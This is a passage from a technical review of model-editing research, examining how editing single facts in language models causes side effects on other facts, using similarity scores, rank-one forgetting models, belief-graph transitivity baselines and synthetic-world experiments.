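Other experiments confirm that the name has a large influence. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject have a cosine similarity close to 1, and that a second edit to that subject tends to disrupt the first. According to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the keys for different subjects are usually almost perpendicular, but the cosine similarity rises to about 0.5 for names as similar as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". An edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed the model's answer about the iPhone 11.

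Shared names and wording could therefore produce much of CLaRE's correlation. If the 1,000 pairs include some facts about the same subject and many about unrelated ones, simply checking whether the names match might also predict side effects well. Baser and colleagues compare CLaRE only with GradSim, so it is unclear how much CLaRE adds to such a check. They could find out by calculating the correlation separately for pairs with different subjects and different prompt formats.

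A comparison with text similarity would also be useful, because text features can predict damage well without any information from inside the edited model. Su and colleagues made a model unlearn sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and measured how much worse it became at predicting other passages. They then predicted this damage from features of the text, such as length, vocabulary and similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model. For Llama 3.1 and the harshest unlearning method, their predictors explained 75% to 82% of the variation in damage on subjects left out of training, and 57% to 71% on a final test subject. However, unlearning 50 passages is very different from editing one fact.

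### What a similarity score leaves out

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects often are not. An entanglement graph based on cosines therefore can't distinguish a premise from a conclusion, or a firm belief from one that is easy to change.

CLaRE also doesn't predict what the new answer will be. Both measures in Baser and colleagues' tests record only the size of a change, so they don't distinguish a correct inference from a new mistake. Qin and colleagues designed GradSim for a different purpose, to predict gains in the correct new answer, so CLaRE's better results don't show that it would better predict entailed changes.

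*Revisiting Ripple Effects* suggests that a similarity score for a pair of facts may not be enough to predict side effects. Its test grouped edits by the cosine between keys, which is close to what CLaRE measures. Damage to facts that should stay the same increased with the cosine. But correct changes in related facts were most common at moderate similarity, and very high similarity could make them rarer if the facts needed different new answers. The clearest predictor of damage was how tightly the facts that should stay the same were clustered, which a score for one pair can't measure because it is a property of the whole group.

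CLaRE is probably less accurate on random pairs than on the pairs Baser and colleagues tested. They chose pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, judging by the logit distances after one AlphaEdit trial. Most pairs in the corpus have CLaRE scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where side effects were small.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of all pairs have large side effects, and that a score flags 90% of those pairs and 5% of the rest. In a sample where half the pairs have large side effects, 95% of the flagged pairs would have them, but among random pairs only 15% would. A graph built from the pairs flagged in a random sample would therefore consist mostly of false edges. The sampling is less of a problem for the comparison with GradSim, because both scores were tested on the same pairs.

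Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk. They found that side effects varied widely when scores were high and were almost always negligible when scores were low. They give six pairs of facts, four of which share a prompt format, as examples of high scores with minimal effects. Changing Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, for instance, hardly affected the answer for Sweden's capital, despite a score of 0.88. But some of the other effects are not obviously minimal. Changing Germany's official language to English in Llama 3 shifted the log-probability of Polish as Poland's language by 1.43. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability changed by a factor of about four.

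If low scores reliably rule out side effects, researchers could use CLaRE to decide which edges not to test. This would save a lot of work, but they could miss some of the most interesting edges. For example, the question about the currency of the *Titanic* lead actor's country may have a low score with DiCaprio's citizenship, even though the answer follows from it. Current editing methods rarely change answers that are this many steps from the edited fact, so testing the score against their side effects would rarely reveal that it misses such edges.

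Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and Baser and colleagues say the same of the link between similar hidden states and interference. To test for a causal relationship, researchers could train a model to represent two facts less similarly while keeping its answers the same, and check whether editing one fact then affects the other less.

The correlation may also hold only for certain kinds of training. In unlearning, *GONE* (2026) reports that the probability of correct answers differs by 10% between the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and those least similar. But Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found almost no correlation between similarity and what models forget during ordinary fine-tuning.

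### Graphical Impact Evaluation

Graphical Impact Evaluation, an older method from *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, uses similarity only to choose which facts to check after an edit. It selects the facts whose embeddings (the model's numerical representations of them) are most similar to the edited fact's, then measures how much the edit changes the model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a statement a lower probability. The aim is to detect damage to facts that are close to the edited fact in the model's hidden space, even if no relation connects them in a database of facts.

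In a test on GPT-2 XL with about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, the method reportedly detected 90% of the total side effect with 10% of the computation needed to check neighbours in the database. Results after a single edit were more mixed. Perplexity rose more on the most similar facts than on the database neighbours with three of the five editing methods, but slightly less with MEND (a learned editor) and MEMIT.

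They also compared the similarity graph with measured side effects. They made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and, after each, drew edges from the edited subject or object to those the edit had affected most. As the edits accumulated, the measured graph became more like the similarity graph and less like the original database. But the measured graph's edges were spread fairly evenly, whereas the similarity graph, much like the database, had a few highly connected nodes and many with few connections. The developers concluded that similarity captures only part of the effect. A fact with many close neighbours in a similarity graph is therefore a reasonable place to look for side effects, but the number of neighbours may be a poor guide to how many answers editing it would change.

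## Influential facts and fragile facts

Some edits change many answers regardless of subject, and some answers change under almost any edit. Either tendency can produce an edge in a belief graph between two beliefs that have no particular connection. If these tendencies account for most of the edges, the graph mostly describes individual beliefs rather than how they depend on one another.

### A formula with no relations in it

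Let E(u, v) be the size of the side effect on v of editing u. The simplest rival to every explanation based on pairs is

E(u, v) = s(u) × f(v)

where s(u) is the strength of the edit to u, and f(v) is the fragility of v. An edit of strength 2 moves a fact of fragility 0.3 by 0.6, whatever the two facts are about. Nothing in the formula depends on whether u and v share a subject, follow from each other or use the same weights.

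Side effects can be put in a table with a row for each edit and a column for each probe fact. If they follow this formula, every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table is a rank-one matrix. (This is different from the rank-one matrix that ROME adds to the model's weights.) Under the formula, if one edit disturbs Marie Curie's birthplace twice as much as Leonardo DiCaprio's language, then so does every other edit, including an edit to DiCaprio's citizenship. The formula needs about 21,000 numbers to describe the 109 million possible edges between the 10,444 claims in the FEVER graph.

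Adding a second product, s₂(u) × f₂(v), gives a matrix of rank two. It can describe, for example, a group of edits that disrupt a particular group of facts unusually strongly. The more products it takes to describe the side effects well, the more those effects depend on the specific combination of edit and fact.

The mechanics of editing give a reason to expect something close to rank one. For a small change in the weights, the effect on v is the inner product of that change with v's gradient. If every edit moved the weights in the same direction, the formula would hold exactly, with s(u) as the distance moved and f(v) as v's sensitivity to movement in that direction. Edits that all make a true-or-false classifier more likely to answer "false" might come close to this.

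### Fine-tuning on whole tasks

Nobody appears to have fitted this formula to a belief graph. The closest large test is in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, where Jin and Ren fine-tuned models on whole tasks instead of editing single facts. They trained a separate copy of OLMo, an open model with public training data, on each of 85 tasks, such as summarizing or answering questions. They then measured how much worse each copy had become at predicting each of 141,876 passages from OLMo's original training data, which gave them a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each passage.

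A rank-one matrix explained more than half of the variance in forgetting, and a rank-three matrix explained at least 69%. An earlier workshop abstract by Jin and Ren described the pattern as "simple multiplicative effects" of the passages and the tasks.

A rank-three approximation explained less of the variance in newer and more capable model families. With 19 tasks for each model, it explained more than 88% for Pythia and MPT, about 75% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and about 65% for OLMo2. The models of 2021 were much weaker than any of these, so strength and fragility may explain more of their belief graphs than they would of a current model's.

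Most of what the simple formula misses is not noise. When Jin and Ren repeated some of the training with a different random seed, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94. If the noise in the two runs was independent, about 94% of the variance was reproducible, so for OLMo a good deal of real structure remains beyond rank three. Some of it has a recognizable subject, such as one component for the 7-billion-parameter model that involved passages from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. The model forgot these passages less after learning to summarize and more after learning certain paraphrasing tasks.

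The training settings also mattered. The table shows how much variance rank three explained for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo over 19 tasks.

| Training | Variance explained by rank three |
|---|---|
| Default | 75% |
| Four times as many examples per step | 85% |
| Low-rank changes to the weights (LoRA), with a higher learning rate | 93% |
| All weights, 2.5 times the default learning rate | 96% |

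Training all the weights at 2.5 times the default learning rate made the model forget much more overall, and how much it forgot depended less on which task it had learned. If edits behave the same way, an editing method that does heavy damage should produce a graph that depends mostly on strength and fragility, and a gentler method should produce one that depends more on relations between facts. But heavy damage can't be the only cause of a simple matrix, because LoRA made the model forget less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

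Jin and Ren found that side effects also depend on how unfamiliar the new training data is, in a small experiment with rotated images of handwritten digits. They trained simple networks on digits turned by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on a new angle. A rank-one approximation explained only about half of the variance when the new angles lay within the original range, but more than 80% when they lay outside it. Training on unfamiliar data seems to have done more uniform damage. Many editing benchmarks use claims that are unfamiliar in a similar sense, such as the Louvre being in Rome, but nobody has tested whether such edits have simpler side effects than plausible ones.

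### How well fragility alone predicts forgetting

A prediction test gives another estimate of how much pairs matter. Jin and Ren fine-tuned an instruction-following version of OLMo on various tasks and tried to predict which questions it would stop answering correctly. For each new task, they used the outcomes for 30 questions to predict the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted losses that were real with the share of real losses that were predicted.

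| Prediction method | Similar tasks | Different kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the task plus effect of the question | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Average over earlier tasks with similar results | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 55.5 | 43.0 |
| Matrix completion plus text embeddings | 59.4 | 43.0 |

Random guessing scored 6.4. The method in the top row achieves nearly all of the improvement over guessing without a term for the pair. Matrix factorization, which can represent some interactions, added 2.4 points on similar tasks and nothing on different ones. Interactions mattered more for some other models. Factorization reduced the typical error in predicting the size of the damage by 22% for MPT, compared with the top row's method, and by 4% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

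Correcting a single mistake is closer to editing a fact than learning a whole task is. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, corrected one mistake at a time, usually with 30 training steps, and checked which of up to 3,600 other questions the model then got wrong. The simplest forecasting method ignored which mistake was being corrected and predicted that the model would get a question wrong if it had often done so after earlier corrections. A second method added a learned measure of how the corrected question and the other question interact.

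| Model and training | Frequency alone | Frequency plus interaction |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

These are also F1 scores. Only 1% to 10% of questions went wrong, so always predicting a loss would score at most about 18. Predicting from frequency alone scores far higher, and adding information about the pair raises the score by another 1.6 to 11.4 points.

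The frequency of past losses also carried over to new kinds of correction better than the interaction measure did. In a test on BART0 with unfamiliar tasks, frequency alone scored 46.2, the interaction measure alone scored 34.9, and the two together scored 50.1. Even the interaction measure may partly reflect fragility, since a learned representation of a question can encode how easily its answer changes.

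### What transitivity looks like by chance

Fragile facts can make a belief graph look logically organized. Suppose that 10% of facts are fragile and flip under any edit with a probability of 0.8, while the rest flip with a probability of 0.01. Each flip is independent of every other, and no fact has any bearing on another. The density of the graph is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089

or 8.9% of possible edges. Now take a chain in which editing A changes B and editing B changes C. The second edge is evidence that C is fragile, because 90% of all edges end at a fragile fact. An edit to A will therefore probably change C as well. The exact probability is the average of the squared flip rates divided by the average flip rate:

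(0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.01²) / 0.089 ≈ 0.72

So 72% of chains are complete in a graph with no reasoning in it, eight times the density. More generally, if facts differ only in fragility, the expected score is

transitivity = density × (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of fragility divided by its mean. Differences in the strength of edits would raise the score further.

The belief graphs that Hase and colleagues built have transitivity scores of 66.64% for FEVER and 24.38% for LeapOfThought, about 39 times and 1.9 times their densities. But the right baseline is a random graph in which every belief keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. Hase and colleagues don't report this baseline, and nobody else appears to have published it.

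The published counts allow a rough estimate of the transitivity expected by chance. On LeapOfThought, the most fragile 5% of beliefs each flip under at least 62% of edits. Even if beliefs otherwise differed in fragility as little as the counts allow, chance would produce a transitivity of about 22.7%. The measured score is less than two percentage points higher, so it provides almost no evidence that the beliefs are logically organized.

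The FEVER result is harder to interpret, because the published counts don't show how fragile the most fragile beliefs are. Chance could give a score as low as 4%. But if about 146 of the 10,444 claims flipped under 90% of edits, chance would give about 68%, and the density and 95th percentile of incoming edges could still match the published figures. FEVER's high score could therefore reflect either real chains of dependence or a small group of very fragile claims. The full list of incoming edges for each claim would show which, without any new edits.

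### Why some facts are fragile

Correcting one answer can flip another on an unrelated topic. In one of Jin and Ren's examples, they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods in public relations. The model had correctly answered that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, but after the correction it answered that they are not.

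| First word of the answer | Score before, on the weight-loss question | Score after | Change | Change on the corrected question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" | −2.23 | −2.63 | −0.40 | −3.78 |
| "Not" | −2.30 | −2.56 | −0.26 | −3.38 |

These scores are logits. On the corrected question, both words were so unlikely that large changes in their scores made no difference to the answer. About a tenth of each change carried over to the weight-loss question, where "duplicates" was ahead by only 0.07, or roughly 52% to 48% between the two words. The correction reduced the score for "duplicates" on that question by 0.14 more than the score for "not", which put "not" ahead.

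An answer is therefore fragile if its lead is small or if its scores move a lot when the weights change. The lead is easy to measure before any edit. If it predicted how many incoming edges a belief would have, that would be good evidence that the edges reflect uncertainty more than dependence. Using a graded measure, such as the change in log-probability, would make small leads matter less but would not reduce the effect of differences in sensitivity.

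Wrong answers probably tend to have small leads, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that they changed more often than right ones. But this can't fully explain fragility, because Jin and Ren considered only questions the model had answered correctly before the correction, and how often an answer had been lost in the past was still a strong predictor.

Less is known about what makes an edit influential. Reversing a firmly held belief takes a larger change to the weights, which should disturb more of the model's other answers. The number of facts a model has learned about a subject may also matter, and experiments with invented facts can vary that number directly.

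Baser and colleagues found that Kate Winslet's citizenship was the most connected fact in GPT-J's entanglement graph, but a hub like this isn't necessarily influential. A fact can have a high cosine with many others just because its hidden state is close to the average of all hidden states. Cosines are also symmetric, so an entanglement graph can't distinguish influential facts from fragile ones.

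### Removing the effects of single facts

To find out whether relations between facts matter, researchers need to remove strength and fragility from the matrix and examine what remains. For graded side effects, the simplest method subtracts averages:

remainder(u, v) = E(u, v) − average for edit u − average for probe v + overall average

The following invented example shows the size of the side effects from two edits on three probe facts, with the remainder in brackets.

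| Edit | DiCaprio's language | The Louvre's country | Date of Bessie Smith's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCaprio's citizenship | 1.0 (+0.4) | 0.2 (−0.4) | 1.5 (0) |
| The Louvre's city | 0.5 (−0.4) | 1.3 (+0.4) | 1.8 (0) |

Both edits have their largest effect on the date of Bessie Smith's death, but none of that effect is specific to either edit. After the subtraction, only the related pairs stand out. This method assumes that an edit's strength and a probe's fragility add together. If they multiply instead, the subtraction won't remove all of their effect. Subtracting the best-fitting rank-one matrix avoids that problem. For flips, a logistic regression can give each edit and each probe its own effect on the odds.

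Rewiring serves the same purpose for a graph of flips. Each swap replaces two randomly chosen edges, A → B and C → D, with A → D and C → B, unless one of the new edges already exists or would join a belief to itself. After many swaps, the graph is random except that every belief has kept its number of incoming and outgoing edges. Repeating the process produces many random graphs, and the real graph's transitivity is informative only if it lies outside the range of theirs. This requires no further queries to the model.

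With either method, researchers could test more fairly whether side effects reflect meaning. They could check whether pairs of related facts, such as those that share a subject or where one follows from the other, have larger remainders than unrelated pairs, or more edges between them than in the rewired graphs. They would also need to control for shared names and wording, which can produce side effects even when the beliefs don't depend on each other.

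Jin and Ren have done part of this for training on examples and tasks. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, the method with both components starts from how often each question was forgotten in the past, so the interaction measure only has to explain what frequency cannot. The gains of 1.6 to 11.4 points come from this. In the later paper, they fitted text embeddings to the errors left by matrix completion, which raised F1 by 1.2 points on similar tasks but didn't help on different ones. They suggest that embeddings may detect specific conflicts, such as two documents that state contradictory facts. These tests have not yet been done for edits to single facts.

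Subtracting averages can also remove evidence of real dependence. If many of a model's beliefs depended on one premise, editing that premise would have many side effects, and subtracting their average would erase some of the evidence. A conclusion that depended on many premises would lose its incoming edges in the same way. Sham edits could help with fragility, because subtracting the rate at which an answer changes under them should remove the effect of instability but keep that of real dependence.

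### Why the reported correlations disagree

For single-fact edits, Baser and colleagues found correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92 between CLaRE scores and side effects, and Qin and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.85 for GradSim. Yet when Jin and Ren compared several measures of similarity with forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, no correlation was above 0.1 in absolute value.

| Measure of similarity between task and passage | Correlation with forgetting (Pearson) |
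|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Hidden states in the last layer | 0.021 |
| Gradients of task and passage | 0.061 |
| Passage gradient and actual change in the weights | −0.003 |

As the last row shows, gradient overlap failed in this setting even when Jin and Ren used the actual change in the weights. This is surprising because that inner product should predict the damage almost perfectly when the change is small. But the training lasted 1,000 steps, so the gradients measured at the start may no longer have been a useful guide. A well-trained model may also have small gradients on its own training data, in which case the damage would depend more on how the gradients change during training. Jin and Ren also compressed the gradients with a random projection, which adds some error.

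The most important difference between the studies is probably the kind of training. ROME and similar methods change a few matrices to edit a fact about one subject, and CLaRE compares hidden states at the subject's name, close to where the change is made. A fine-tuning task contains many examples and changes every layer, so a single similarity score summarizes far more.

*What Will My Model Forget?* reports a result that supports this explanation. One forecast used the similarity of the model's final hidden states to estimate how much of the change in a corrected question's logits would carry over to another question. When Jin and Ren trained only FLAN-T5 Large's output layer, which reads those hidden states directly, the forecast had an F1 of 68.4, compared with 60.0 for frequency alone. When they trained all the weights, it had an F1 of 12.7, compared with 48.4 for frequency alone. BART0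 showed a smaller reversal. The same similarity measure worked well only when it described the input to the weights that changed.

The choice of pairs also affects the correlation. Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, whereas Jin and Ren's matrix includes every combination of task and passage. A wider range raises a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 in a sample where the similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If their standard deviation in the whole population is only 0.1, and the slope and noise are unchanged, the correlation there is about 0.57. This example doesn't use measurements of CLaRE, and the effect it shows wouldn't by itself reduce a correlation of 0.9 to nearly zero.

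Qin and colleagues and Baser and colleagues may disagree about facts that should stay the same because one study records the direction of each change and the other records only its size. This difference is less likely to explain Jin and Ren's results, because they are most interested in forgetting, which is the change that damage normally causes. Nobody has reported both signed and absolute changes for the same set of edits.

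Differences between individual facts can create a correlation between the score and side effects across pairs, even if the score contains no information about which edit affects which fact. If some facts have hidden states close to the average and are also easy to disturb, pairs that include them will have both high cosines and large side effects. Baser and colleagues also plotted the effects of one edited fact on many others, and side effects still rose with the CLaRE score. Differences in edit strength can't explain this, since each plot had only one edit, but differences in the fragility of the other facts could.

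A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. With 300 facts, researchers could measure all 89,700 ordered pairs with 300 edits, without selecting pairs by their side effects. They could record signed and absolute changes, then subtract each edit's average and each probe's average from both the side effects and the similarity scores. If the adjusted CLaRE or GradSim scores still predicted the adjusted side effects, they would be measuring something about the pair. If the correlation disappeared, the original scores would mainly reflect which facts are influential and which are fragile.

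## Experiments where the true structure is known

Subtracting averages or rewiring a graph can show which edges are specific to a pair of facts, but not whether those edges are right. We can't check an inferred graph for a real model because nobody knows how the model's beliefs depend on one another. For example, the edge from "Hot Right Now" to the date of Bessie Smith's death is probably an error, but we can't rule out that the model connects the two in some way.

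Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a set of facts and training a small model on nothing else. They then know which facts follow from which and how many there are about each subject, and they can check every answer after an edit. However, the model's beliefs may not depend on one another in the same way as the facts. If the model has memorized a conclusion instead of deriving it from its premises, a correct graph of its beliefs would have no edge between them, even though the conclusion follows from the premises.

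### Random facts

Takahashi and colleagues invented 200 entities and 50 relations and used them to build two random graphs. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be connected, so most entities had a similar number of facts. In the other, a few entities had very many connections and most had few, which is more like real knowledge. Each entity and relation had five single-token names, and each fact was written as three tokens, for the subject, relation and object. They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on 20% of the possible wordings. The models then answered at least 99% of all wordings correctly, so they had learned which names meant the same thing.

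No fact in this design follows from another, so a correct belief graph would have edges only between different wordings of the same fact. The table shows the results of Takahashi and colleagues' edits with ROME.

| Graph and model | Other facts about the subject kept | Facts with the same relation kept | Rewordings of the edited fact that got the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 57.2% | 100.0% | 95.1% |
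| Even, 12 layers | 39.6% | 99.8% | 45.2% |
| Even, 24 layers | 35.9% | 99.1% | 17.3% |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 47.6% | 99.9% | 76.6% |
| Uneven, 12 layers | 24.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 16.5% | 99.8% | 75.9% |

Nearly all the false edges would join facts about the same subject. In the 24-layer model of the even graph, an edit changed almost two-thirds of the subject's other facts, which should have stayed the same. Only 17% of rewordings of the edited fact got the new answer, though all of them should have.

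For most of the lost facts, the model seems to have given a third answer unrelated to the edit, rather than the edit's new answer. In the 12-layer model of the uneven graph, the old answer was still more probable than the new one for 82% of the subject's other facts, but it was the model's top answer for only 25%. This suggests that a third answer ranked first for more than half of them.

Part of this is ROME's usual effect on other facts about the edited subject. That effect is at full strength here because the subject is always the first token, so its key is the same no matter which relation follows.

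The size of the shift in the edited layer explains only part of the difference between the two groups. In the 6-layer model of the even graph, the average shift was 19.2 for facts about the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation. In the 24-layer model of the uneven graph, the shifts were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, but 16.5% of the facts about the same subject survived, compared with 99.8% of the facts with the same relation. Later layers must have responded very differently to shifts of similar size.

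### Subjects with many facts

These experiments also partly explain what makes a fact influential. Takahashi and colleagues measured how much editing each subject reduced the model's accuracy, and compared that drop with the subject's degree (its number of connections). In the uneven graph, the rank correlation was 0.82 for the 6-layer model, 0.89 for the 12-layer model and 0.94 for the 24-layer model. In the even graph, it was only 0.26 to 0.33.

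Some of this correlation probably arises because subjects with more facts have more facts to spoil. If an edit spoils about half of a subject's other facts, it will spoil 30 if there are 60 and three if there are six. The weaker correlation in the even graph is also unsurprising, because its subjects differ less in degree. A belief may therefore have many outgoing edges because the model knows a lot about its subject, even if no other belief depends on it.

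Damage also tended to be greater when the edit moved the subject's hidden state further. The correlation was about 0.3 in the even graph. In the uneven graph, it was 0.64 in the 6-layer model and 0.71 in the 12-layer model, but −0.05 in the 24-layer model, so the distance moved predicts damage less reliably than the number of connections does.

Takahashi and colleagues then asked which of a subject's other facts an edit changes, and compared changed and unchanged facts on three measures:

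- Relation similarity is how closely the model's representation of the fact's relation matches that of the edited relation. It was higher for changed facts in all six models, by amounts ranging from 0.59 against 0.49 to 0.54 against 0.51.
- Object density is how tightly packed the model's final representations are around the fact. It was slightly higher for changed facts in four models and clearly higher in one (0.48 against 0.40), but lower in the 6-layer model of the even graph.
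- Distortion is how far the fact's final representation moved, divided by how far the subject's representation moved. It was higher for changed facts in every model, for example 4.25 against 3.46 in the 24-layer model of the even graph.

These relations are random and have no meaning beyond the facts that use them, so their similarity reflects how the model happened to represent them and is not evidence that meaning matters. Distortion is less informative than it seems, because calculating it requires the edited model. Its divisor is also the same for all facts about the same subject after any one edit, so the result shows little more than that facts whose representations moved further were more likely to change.

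### Facts arranged in circles

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, designed a world where an edit has logical consequences, unlike in a world of random facts. They arranged 2,048 entities in three independent circular orders. For each order, the model had to learn every entity's neighbours one to four steps away in both directions, for a total of 24 relations and 49,152 facts.

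They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts and left out some facts whose reverse was in the training data. For example, the model might see that entity 2 comes after entity 1, but not that entity 1 comes before entity 2. The model clearly learned how the facts fit together. It gave the right answer for 94% to 99% of the missing facts and for 79% to 94% of new questions that combined two relations. Its hidden states also formed rings that matched the circular orders.

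The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one. If entity 2 comes after entity 1 and an edit changes that answer to entity 3, the distance is 1, because 2 and 3 are neighbours. The simplest way to make the other facts consistent with this edit is to swap 2 and 3. In the edited order, eight facts are about each of these entities and 16 have one of them as the answer, so the swap would change at most 32 of the 49,152 facts. Nothing in the other two orders should change.

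To measure the damage to the rings, Nishi and colleagues calculated the distance between the hidden states of every pair of entities, before and after the edit. With D for the table of distances,

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if no distance changes. It measures movement and not only the loss of the ring shape, so it would also rise if two entities swapped places or if the whole ring grew evenly.

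The next table gives the average results of ROME edits that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Accuracy here is on facts from training, and the losses are in percentage points.

| Edit distance | Accuracy lost in the edited order | Accuracy lost in an independent order | R in the edited order, relative to distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 14.6 |
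| 4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 15.5 |

The edits damaged independent orders as much as the edited one, so a belief graph based on them would not show that the facts belong to three separate orders. The few dozen changes that should follow from an edit would be lost among tens of thousands that shouldn't. The graph would also depend heavily on the choice of new answer. Changing the answer to a neighbouring entity would flip about 2% of the other facts, while changing it to an entity three steps away would flip about three-quarters. The model had learned the true structure before the edit, but this pattern is what one would expect from general damage.

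Accuracy fell more when the distortion was larger. Even edits that corrected one of the model's own mistakes reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average, and among these edits R accounted for about 90% of the variation in the loss. Nishi and colleagues argue that shattered representations cause the errors, though they don't claim to have proved it. They point out that varying the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry. But a more distant answer probably also needs a larger change to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the errors. They also measured R near the end of a very short model, where a distorted representation and a wrong answer are almost the same thing.

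The model's small size makes the damage worse. Each of its hidden states has only 24 numbers. If its keys have four times as many, as is standard, the typical overlap between two random keys is about 10%, compared with 0.8% in GPT-J. A single edit therefore affects unrelated facts much more than it would in a large model.

Nishi and colleagues found weaker versions of the same pattern in pretrained models. In Llama 3 8B, which represents the months of the year as a ring, they used MEMIT to make 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. Larger shifts distorted the ring more and gradually lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They also distorted the ring of months more in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited the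 location of each of 25 European cities to another country. Choosing the country furthest from the original in the model's representation, instead of the nearest, increased the distortion by only about 15% on average.

### Facts that make other facts likely

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* describes a test with an exact standard for how much each belief should change after an edit. The test includes probabilistic dependencies, such as that someone who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect.

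The researchers took 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects from Wikidata and made some relations depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, place of birth affects citizenship, and a player's position affects their sports team. Some pairs are less natural, such as a sport and a time zone, because the researchers chose relations that often occur together in the database. They generated ten sentences for each fact, up to four of them with a wrong answer, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on these sentences. The model learned more than 90% of the facts.

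Their standard is a Bayesian model that learns from the same sentences by counting. If the corpus gives answer o for a subject and relation nₒ times, the model's probability for that answer is

p(o) = (1 + nₒ) / Σ (1 + n)

where the sum covers all possible answers. For a dependent fact, such as an occupation, it averages over everything the subject might have studied:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

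The Bayesian model treats each edit as new evidence just strong enough to give the new answer a probability of at least 95%. In an invented example, Arthur Green studied at either a school of architecture or a school of music, and 70% of people from the first and 10% of people from the second are architects. If the probability that he studied at the school of architecture is 90%, the probability that he is an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If an edit changes the answer to the school of music and lowers the probability of the school of architecture to 5%, the probability that he is an architect falls to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13.

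The researchers then edited the transformer with a rank-one change similar to ROME's. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to the dependent question. An answer counts as correct if it matches the Bayesian model's, and the error is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Fact | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
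|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The transformer almost never gave the right new answer to the dependent question. It probably kept its old answer in most cases. When an edit only corrected something the transformer had failed to learn, 97% of its answers about the subject's dependent fact were still right. A belief graph made with these edits would therefore have few false edges but would also lack most of the true ones.

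This result is very different from what Takahashi and colleagues found, although both studies used rank-one changes. The results probably differ because ROME stores the new value under the subject's name, whereas this method adjusts the weights to improve the answer to the whole prompt, so the change can also depend on the relation.

The corpus also contained statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the researchers could test whether the transformer's beliefs were logically coherent. They measured how far its probabilities were from satisfying four equations involving the edited statement, A, and an unrelated statement, B.

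| Equation | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of completing A with its answer = probability that "A is true" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last two equations hold only if A and B are independent, a reasonable assumption here because B is an arbitrary other sentence. Only the first error grew noticeably. The edited model completed a sentence with the new university but did not come to judge the completed sentence true. The other errors were just as large before the edit, so editing did not cause them. The model had never learned what the connectives mean, and an edit cannot reveal logical relations that the model doesn't use.

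### Whether the model learned the dependence

The same problem may affect the dependent facts. The transformer was 97% accurate before the edits, but it may have learned people's occupations from direct statements in the corpus rather than inferring them from their education. Two later studies help separate what a model has learned from what an edit can change.

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained 31-million-parameter models on facts written in an invented vocabulary, so that unrelated names never shared a token. One set of facts had the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". They trained a model on all three kinds of statement and then edited its facts about where people worked. ROME and two forms of fine-tuning all made single edits successfully, but almost none of the edits changed the model's answer about where the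 person lived.

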